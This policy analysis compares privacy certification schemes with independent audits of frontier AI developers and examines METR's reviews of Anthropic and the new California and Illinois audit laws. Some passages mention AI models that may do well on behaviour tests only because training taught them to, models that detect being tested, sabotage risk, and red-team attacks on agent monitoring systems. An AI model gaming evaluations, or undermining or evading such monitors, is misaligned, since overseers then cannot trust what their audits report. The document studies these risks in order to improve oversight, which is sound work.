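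A business customer is in a stronger position because it can refuse to sign a contract. PrivacyMark's membership suggests how much this matters. Of its 17,788 holders, 64% provide information services or research (7,352) or other business services (3,957), and many companies in these industries handle data for other businesses. Hotels and restaurants also collect a lot of customer details, but only six hotels and six restaurants have the mark.

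The timing of PrivacyMark's growth also supports this explanation. The scheme grew from 1,294 holders in March 2005 to 7,347 two years later, and Japan's personal information law came fully into force in April 2005. The law did not require the mark, but it required companies to supervise contractors that handled personal data for them, and asking for a certificate was an easy way to start. The law also made privacy more prominent in general, which may have contributed to the growth.

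Public contracts add to the demand. JIPDEC's leaflet on the mark's benefits, *プライバシーマーク取得のメリット*, reports that the number of public tenders requiring the mark rose by 25% between fiscal 2021 and 2024. It also reports that 84% of holders say the mark lets them meet clients' demands or bid for work. A certifier will tend to present its own scheme favorably, but the industries of the scheme's members also suggest that clients and public contracts create demand for the mark.

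Security certificates have spread in a similar way. The International Organization for Standardization counted more than 70,000 valid ISO 27001 certificates worldwide in its survey for 2022. Business customers often demand one, or a SOC 2 report. The allegations against Delve suggest that such demand doesn't guarantee careful reviews, because a buyer that only needs a document for its files may be content with the fastest auditor.

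Customer demand is therefore the best-supported explanation for the differences in uptake, but it does not explain why seals were so common on the busiest American sites, which had less need to reassure visitors. Those companies had a political reason to join, since they hoped to avoid a privacy law.

### When certification is compulsory

A government can raise uptake by requiring certification. South Korea has long required large telecommunications and online companies to hold an information security certificate called ISMS. A broader certificate that also covers personal data, ISMS-P, was voluntary.

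In April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, discovered a breach that exposed the SIM data of about 23 million subscribers. The company held an ISMS-P certificate. The Personal Information Protection Commission noted that the certificate covered some customer management systems and told SK Telecom to extend it to the mobile network, where the breach had occurred. In November the online retailer Coupang, which was also certified, disclosed a leak from about 33.7 million customer accounts.

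These breaches do not prove that certification was useless. Companies with millions of customers attract more attackers than small ones, so a fair test would compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones. A compulsory scheme makes that comparison almost impossible because it leaves few uncertified companies.

In December 2025 the government announced that it would make ISMS-P compulsory for major telecommunications companies, large online platforms and important public systems. It also promised more on-site technical testing and the cancellation of certificates when reviewers find serious defects. These two changes address the apparent weakness more directly than compulsory certification does, since SK Telecom and Coupang were already certified.

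New York City had trouble getting companies to obey an audit law. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have needed a yearly independent audit of those tools for race and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance*. Student investigators searched the employers' websites as a job applicant might, and found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, equal to 4.6% of the employers. The compliance rate is unknown because outsiders cannot tell how many of the employers use a tool that the law covers. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, or might have no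 such tool.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers' discretion could also explain the results, because an employer with a bad result could decide that the law did not apply.

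The city did little to find violations. A review by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Operators misdirected three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

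Compulsion can solve the problem of uptake, then, if a regulator knows which companies the law covers and looks for those that ignore it.

### Strict review or wide membership

A voluntary certifier can attract members by asking less of them. The clearest example is the Better Business Bureau, whose reliability seal had far more members than its privacy seal. Edelman found the reliability seal's members somewhat less trustworthy. The comparison is imperfect because the two seals covered different matters and may have appealed to different businesses.

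Careful review also needs people. PrivacyMark has 1,371 assessors, or roughly one for every thirteen holders of its mark, and about half of the assessors are provisional. If applications arrive faster than a certifier can train reviewers, as BBBOnLine's backlog suggests can happen, the certifier has to make companies wait, hire less experienced staff or do less work on each application.

PrivacyMark has had some of the problems that come with size. JIPDEC's *2025年度個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2026), its yearly summary of incidents, counts 10,633 reports from about 11% of holders (2,021). Many may be minor, since the count includes parcels that delivery firms took to the wrong address. A scheme that collects such reports will also look worse than one that doesn't. PrivacyMark has also stopped growing, which JIPDEC (2026) blames on weak recruitment and more withdrawals.

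The same choice arises when governments decide who may certify. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a British government unit, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which weak certificates undermine trust in sound ones. But it warns too that strict requirements for certifiers could keep out new firms with better methods.

The trade-off is less severe when a certificate is worth more to the company. Suppose a thorough review costs $60,000 in fees and staff time. A website that expects $8,000 a year in extra sales will refuse unless the certifier offers a much cheaper review. A contractor that needs the certificate for a $500,000 contract will probably pay. Outside demand can therefore support a strict standard, as long as whoever creates the demand also cares how strict the review is.

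### What could bring in AI developers

The most direct way to get frontier AI developers audited would be to require audits by law. New York's experience suggests that such a law should base coverage on facts an outsider can check, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. If developers could decide for themselves whether their models were dangerous enough to need an audit, the regulator would struggle to know how many developers the law covered, as in New York.

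Japan's public tenders are a good precedent for using government purchasing to encourage audits. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless an auditor had examined the developer's safety practices. This would work only on developers that want government business. The agency would have to ask explicitly about models the developer uses internally. It would also have to be willing to go without the product, which is difficult if the best model comes from a company that refuses the audit.

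Insurers could charge developers less if they have had a recent audit, or refuse to insure those that haven't. Their influence depends on whether developers need the insurance. A very rich company can bear many losses itself, and a discount matters little to it if the audit delays a profitable release.

Investors have more to offer because frontier models are so expensive to train. They could make an audit a condition of funding and demand to see the full report. But they profit when a developer releases products quickly, and an investor that insists on a strict audit may lose the deal to one that does not. A private report to investors would not help the public unless the developer had to publish the main findings.

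Developers could also volunteer to head off regulation, as the busiest websites apparently did around 2000. That motive can bring many participants into a scheme quickly, but it lasts only as long as the threat of regulation.

### Uptake among a handful of companies

If only five developers were eligible for an audit scheme and four joined, uptake would be 80%, far higher than any privacy scheme achieved. Yet the developer that stayed out could be the one with the most capable models and the weakest safeguards.

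The FTC faced a mild version of this problem in 2000 and weighted some of its results by traffic. In its random sample, 41% of the sites that collected identifying information met its basic standards for notice and choice, but the weighted figure was 58%, because busier sites did better. A similar measure for AI might weight each developer by its number of users or its computing power, but neither measures danger well, since a model with few users could still help someone make a weapon.

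A list naming each developer and what its audit covered would be more useful than a simple count, which would hide gaps like those in IBM's CBPR certificate. If all five developers had certificates that covered only their public chatbots, uptake would be 100%, but outsiders would still know nothing about the models the developers ran internally. The figure would also leave out a sixth developer in a country without a recognised auditor.

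## How far the comparison with frontier AI developers holds

The record of privacy certification is evidence about AI auditing only if the two are alike in the respects that caused the failures. The argument has three steps:

1. Privacy certifiers failed largely because their clients paid them, the evidence was confidential, the public could not judge their work, and accepting documents was easier than testing conduct.
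2. Auditors of frontier AI developers work under the same conditions.
3. AI auditing will therefore fail in the same way unless someone designs it differently.

The first premise is fairly well supported. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once a central pool paid them and engineering colleges re-checked their work. The TRUSTe and Facebook cases are consistent with the other causes on the list, though no experiment has tested those causes. These conditions do not always lead to failure. Manufacturers also pay the laboratories that test products for Common Criteria certificates, yet those certificates were informative. The second premise is more doubtful, since an AI developer differs from a website in ways that could make auditing either harder or easier.

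### Conditions that carry over

Companies pay the privacy certifiers that assess them. This is only partly true of AI developers, because some evaluators take no fees from them. But developers can influence evaluators in other ways. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to private information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

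AI developers have stronger reasons for confidentiality than most companies that seek privacy certification. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. These concerns hardly apply to a photo-sharing company's deletion procedure. An AI auditor will therefore have to withhold more, and readers will have to take more on trust.

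Buck, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. Buck does not mean it as an accusation, since such a report lets outsiders learn something without seeing trade secrets. A privacy seal was the extreme case, because visitors saw a conclusion and no evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for developers to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit evaluator, but was giving a personal view.

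The pressure to accept documents also carries over to AI audits. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's experience, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and auditors mainly need access to people. But auditors who work beside a company's staff also go for drinks with them on Fridays, and Chiodo thinks it becomes difficult to criticise people who are almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that placing auditors inside a company was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors may therefore lose some independence in getting better evidence, a trade-off that privacy certifiers who never left their own offices hardly faced.

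### What makes AI harder to audit

Two competent auditors should agree on whether a photo app has erased a picture, but according to Cotra, there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also finds developers' claims about such risks too vague to verify or disprove.

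TRUSTe neglected tests that already existed. An honest, well-funded AI auditor could run every available test and still reach the wrong conclusion. Better incentives would therefore improve AI audits less than they improved pollution audits in Gujarat, where auditors already knew how to measure emissions.

Models also change faster than auditors can report on them. On November 5, 2026, METR published a review of the risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. The same day, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. If that is right, a yearly review now has to cover about as much progress as Anthropic used to make in two years.

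The worst harms from AI would be rare, so an auditor gets little feedback. Suppose a lenient auditor leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a strict one leaves 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% (0.99^10) under the lenient auditor and about 99% (0.999^10) under the strict one. Ten such years should therefore multiply an observer's odds that the auditor is strict by only about 1.1. Edelman could compare TRUSTe's members with half a million other sites, and users sent in thousands of complaints, but nobody will have comparable data on AI catastrophes. Smaller incidents provide some feedback. For example, METR investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

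Privacy researchers could test certified apps and websites without permission. Outsiders can also test an AI model that is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to examine the company's internal models and records. Public testers also depend on developers for access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

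Buck describes a dilemma for anyone rating developers that withhold information. If the rater makes its best guess about what a developer hasn't disclosed, the developer benefits from hiding anything bad. If the rater assumes the worst, people inside the company may dismiss the rating. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the scores less credible.

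Models may also detect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### A few closely watched companies

No regulator could have closely monitored all of TRUSTe's 1,554 members, but journalists, researchers and officials can follow each of five AI developers. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace drew long commentaries within days. One of them, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), suggested that Congress should try to see the full report and pointed to a proposal to subpoena the company. TRUSTe's reviews could not have attracted such attention, because visitors to members' websites saw only the seal.

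AI also has expert reviewers who do not depend on clients' fees. METR announced on its *Updates* page in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This does not make it independent in every way, but it can afford to lose a client, which TRUSTe could not.

Some governments test AI models themselves. In a UK parliamentary written answer headed *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore said on December 3 that the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. Ruberry's report suggests that there have been exceptions. Even so, certified websites usually did not face routine testing by a public body.

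### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues for its estimate of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. These reviews are the best available test of whether AI evaluators behave like privacy certifiers.

In March, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company had mostly presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. That month METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

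METR's May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

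METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. It published its original review alongside an updated one and advised people to read the original, so anyone can see what METR thought before the company responded. When TRUSTe asked applicants to change their policies, outsiders saw only the result. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, but it did not examine whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

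METR's access became much deeper in August. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's offer included measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR apparently worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

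This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Its public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that the overall speed-up was plausibly above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

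METR's estimate was uncertain, but it published enough for readers to see why. Its main analysis of test scores put Anthropic's recent pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic did so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. The redacted copies of the Google and Facebook assessments gave readers no such guide. Knowing where the gaps are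 is useful, but readers still cannot check METR's reasoning about the missing evidence.

A committee of the British House of Commons tried to get the full version of METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on December 4 in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same heading. Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a fear of competitors is no reason to withhold a document from a committee that would not publish it. Byrne has a point, because the company's stated reason justifies keeping the evidence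 from competitors but does not explain why METR should be its only outside reader.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it received free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Several developers give METR free access, which also supports its research and engineering. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR does not seem to depend on free access from any one developer, but this would be easier to judge if METR published how much the access is worth.

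| | TRUSTe | Facebook's assessor under the 2012 order | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The client | Facebook | Outside funders, with free use of models from developers |
| Who chose the reviewer | The client | Facebook, with FTC approval | Anthropic |
| What outsiders saw | A seal | Redacted copies, after freedom of information requests | A published report that disclosed the redactions |
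| Result | Two revocations in ten years | A clean opinion in 2017 | Several published disagreements |

METR was more candid than TRUSTe's record alone would suggest. The reasons for TRUSTe's leniency might have led us to expect this, because METR earns no fee from a favourable review and has no certificate to renew. Its reputation also depends on researchers who read its reports. METR's conduct therefore supports the argument's first premise, about what caused the failures, but counts against the second, at least for this one evaluator.

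One evaluator's first year of deep access is limited evidence, though. In both of its reviews of the research sections, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Telling a company that its model is too dangerous to release would strain the relationship more than criticising its reasoning, and these reviews don't show whether METR would keep its access after doing so. Anthropic also volunteered to be reviewed, and a developer that expected a bad review could choose not to invite anyone. METR conceded in 2025 that its review practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

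Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. After the essay appeared in September, METR published its sharpest disagreement with Anthropic, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it, though the point about authority still stands.

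METR's work with several developers at once shows another drawback of relying on their consent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Buck, METR deliberately made the findings very hard to use for comparing the four. That may have been a sensible concession for access to all of them, but it leaves a customer or legislator unable to tell which developer was the weakest.

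### Finance, aviation and product testing

Financial auditing is another possible comparison. Unlike the privacy seals, financial audits are legally required for every public company and cover the company's accounts as a whole. The auditor works with confidential records, applies a standard that the company did not write and can refuse a clean opinion. A public board then inspects the auditor's work. This makes financial auditing the closest model for checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy, and Brundage and colleagues rely on it heavily. But accounts are in dollars, which accountants mostly agree on how to add up, and there is no comparable unit for the risk that a model will deceive its users. Financial auditing also shares the worst feature of the privacy schemes, which is that the audited company pays the auditor.

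In aviation, the government must approve a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The government must also approve significant design changes, and a separate agency investigates accidents. This is a good model for rare, severe harms, where waiting for complaints would be reckless. Websites, by contrast, never needed a privacy seal before they could serve users.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how even that certification system can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The aircraft had a flight-control system that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing made the flight-control system more powerful during development, and some of the officials reviewing the aircraft did not know about the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI developer could just as easily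 change a model after an auditor had looked at it. Aviation regulators also have decades of accident data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, while AI auditors have neither.

Product testing laboratories examine the product instead of the maker's account of it. Underwriters Laboratories, which began by testing electrical equipment for American fire insurers in 1894, tests samples and also makes unannounced visits to factories that use its mark. Manufacturers pay for the testing, but insurers, retailers and building inspectors want the mark and have reasons to care whether it is reliable. Testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon is more like this work than like a privacy review. A model is harder to test thoroughly than a toaster, though, because users can ask it anything and it can therefore fail in many more ways.

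Product certifiers can also rely on paperwork. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV visited eight times in ten years, always by appointment, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. French health inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010.

Product testing is the best guide to measuring what an AI model can do, aviation to deciding whether it is ready for release, and finance to examining the developer's conduct. The privacy schemes are the best guide to what happens when a company wants a badge to show the public and no law makes the badge hard to get. AI developers that volunteer for audits now are in nearly this position.

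### Should public inspectors do the work instead?

The implant case supports the more radical conclusion that governments should send their own inspectors instead of relying on private auditors. The privacy record also supports it. New York's attorney general exposed TRUSTe's faulty scans and the FTC established that TRUSTe had missed its reviews, whereas private certifiers seldom exposed anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges draws a similar contrast between those supervisors, whom a bank cannot remove, and METR, whose access Anthropic can end whenever it likes.

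Brundage and colleagues reply that governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do the job alone. Their view deserves some caution because the group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could gain work from private auditing. The concern about capacity is still reasonable, because qualified evaluators are scarce and AI companies can outbid any government for them.

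Public inspectors have also failed even when they had all the powers they needed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The Fed's own review found that the supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. A government that wants its country's AI companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors could be just as slow to act on an inspector's findings.

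Inspectors might also publish less than METR does. American law keeps bank examiners' findings confidential, so depositors at Silicon Valley Bank learned of the examiners' warnings only after the bank had failed. METR was at least able to publish its conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted the evidence behind them.

Gyges's point about authority still stands, because an evaluator can't use its expertise if the developer can shut it out. The British institute has expertise and public funding, yet Anthropic declined to give it a model. A law could give a public body the power to demand access and let that body hire METR or another evaluator to do the testing. The evaluator would then no longer need the developer's goodwill, and the government would not have to recruit all the experts itself.

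## How AI audit laws and schemes deal with these failures

California and Illinois both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. California's law regulates AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Illinois's law requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year but does little to supervise the auditors. A bill in Congress would both require audits and regulate auditors, and OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed rules of their own.

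### California's independent verification organizations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on September 9, 2026. The law lets California designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

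An applicant will have to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the assessment's result.

The ban on conditional fees addresses a problem at TRUSTe, which earned a fee only when it certified a site. But the developer still chooses its IVO and can hire a different one the next year.

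The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds include false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. But the law does not require the agency to inspect any audits. Each IVO will send an annual report that summarises its methods and discloses changes to its governance and funding. The report need not include the IVO's findings, so the agency might not learn from it whether the IVO has ever criticised a developer.

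Developers do not have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could present a favourable report, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never tested the feature that caused the harm. This is fairer to victims than treating an assessor's approval as a full defence, but it gives developers little reason to pay for an audit. Few companies joined the privacy schemes when certification offered them so little benefit.

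### From legal protection to a voluntary designation

SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward for certification. Under the 2025 version, summarised in Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025), if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. They would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that stopped meeting the certifiers' requirements.

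Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. With or without a certificate, the patient's family would have to show that the developer had been careless. Under the 2025 bill, the certificate would have counted as proof of care unless the family could produce evidence to the contrary, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

The presumption would probably have attracted developers, but it would also have made lax certifiers more dangerous. Besides misleading people, as bad website seals did, a bad certificate under this bill could have caused an injured person to lose a lawsuit. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025.

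The next version dropped the presumption and replaced the Attorney General with a state commission, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By July 2026, the bill required the commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond compliance. IVOs were to be the auditors who specialised in the advanced standard.

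*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, collects the arguments. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the advanced level because it would give careful developers a credible way to show that they exceeded the minimum. The group also argued that a commission could keep standards current, whereas technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport. TechNet, a trade association, pointed out that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes, so a developer could face several incompatible definitions of best practice.

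With two levels, customers might also have noticed only that a product had a certificate, and not which level it had earned. ControlScan created a similar risk by giving its lesser seals to sites that had failed to earn the better ones. The final amendments removed both the levels and the commission, which addressed much of the opponents' criticism but left IVOs without a state safety standard to apply. Instead, the agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

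The amendments also changed the supervisor. The July version placed the commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency. Newsom had chosen Rohit Chopra, who had criticized "lifetime approval" at the FTC, to lead that agency. The enacted law assigns supervision to a different agency and sets no end date for an IVO's designation, though the agency could add one in its rules.

### California's auditor registry

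Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon might not count, in which case an unregistered firm could still sell one.

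The public registry will show the laws each auditor works with, the standards it applies and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate. Auditors must put their registration number on advertisements for covered audits. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement, but a state-issued number may still reassure customers much as privacy seals did.

Some of the rules address failures seen in earlier schemes. An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it designed, built or operated for the client. This restricts the kind of double role that Kratos had at Microsoft, though the auditor may still be allowed to give advice that stops short of design. The audit report must also disclose any material gaps in the evidence and anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. But it need not mention subjects that the developer kept out of the scope, and such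 exclusions were the more likely problem at Facebook. The auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version of the law would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with a client until twelve months after the audit. The final law only prohibits them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and immediately ask the client for a job.

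The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem. New York City relied on a similar process for its law on hiring tools and received almost no complaints. Few people besides the auditor's staff and the client will know enough about an AI audit to complain, and a client with a flattering report has no reason to. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on the law's protection for whistleblowers on the auditor's staff. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so investigators should have something to examine if a whistleblower comes forward.

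Accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reports if they follow their profession's standards. The state's accountancy board investigates them. This arrangement may work well for independence, since accountants have had rules on it for decades. It is less reassuring about scope, because the accountants who reviewed Google and Facebook could follow professional standards while testing controls that the companies had chosen.

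Versions of several earlier California bills, including SB 53 on frontier AI, required audits, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026. The Assembly committee suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct an audit and to what standard. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the trade publication CIO Dive that the two new laws were a first step towards a system that requires more audits.

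Virginia's HB 797 directed a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license IVOs, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, which supports such laws. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, but Virginia currently has no licensed auditors and no requirement to use them.

A more ambitious California bill, reported in December, would place auditors inside large developers. The auditors could learn of changes as they happened instead of months later, but working there might make them less independent.

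### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin in 2028. The engrossed text, a version from before the signing, covers any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both criteria are measurable, unlike New York City's test for hiring tools. From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois, so the state should know whom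 to check.

Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including security, incident response and risks from models that the developer uses internally. An auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and public reports, and describes any material deviations.

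Google chose the controls for its own privacy assessment, so a list of topics set by the state is an improvement. But the developer still decides what to promise on each topic. If it promises to test models only before a public release, for example, its employees could use an untested model for months without affecting the report. A developer could also get a clean report more easily by promising less. It would have to publish its reasons for any material change, though, so outsiders might notice.

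The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all "materials" it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. If Maurice Chiodo is right that auditors mainly need access to people, "materials" is too narrow. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, which could leave little evidence for checking the audit later.

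Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A missed audit would therefore be obvious, unlike TRUSTe's missed reviews. However, the developer makes the redactions itself. It must describe what it removed and why, but under the law state officials also receive a redacted copy, so they may not be able to tell whether the developer has hidden a serious finding.

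No state office licenses or inspects the auditors. They must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which give little guidance on how to test a model. The FTC's orders against Google and Facebook had the same weakness. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Bogen and two colleagues warn that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build.

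The Illinois law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity from a critical audit may worry developers more than the fine.

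### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in a House committee. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties according to a developer's size. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an auditor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The bill calls these auditors IVOs too, but they would need a federal licence instead of California's designation.

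A licensed auditor would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate as well as whether it had kept its promises. It could therefore criticise a developer for testing its models only before release, even if the developer had promised nothing more. The measures would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge. If a model would speed up cancer research but might also help someone start an epidemic, two honest auditors could disagree about whether the benefits were worth the risk. The developer could then hire the one who valued the research more highly.

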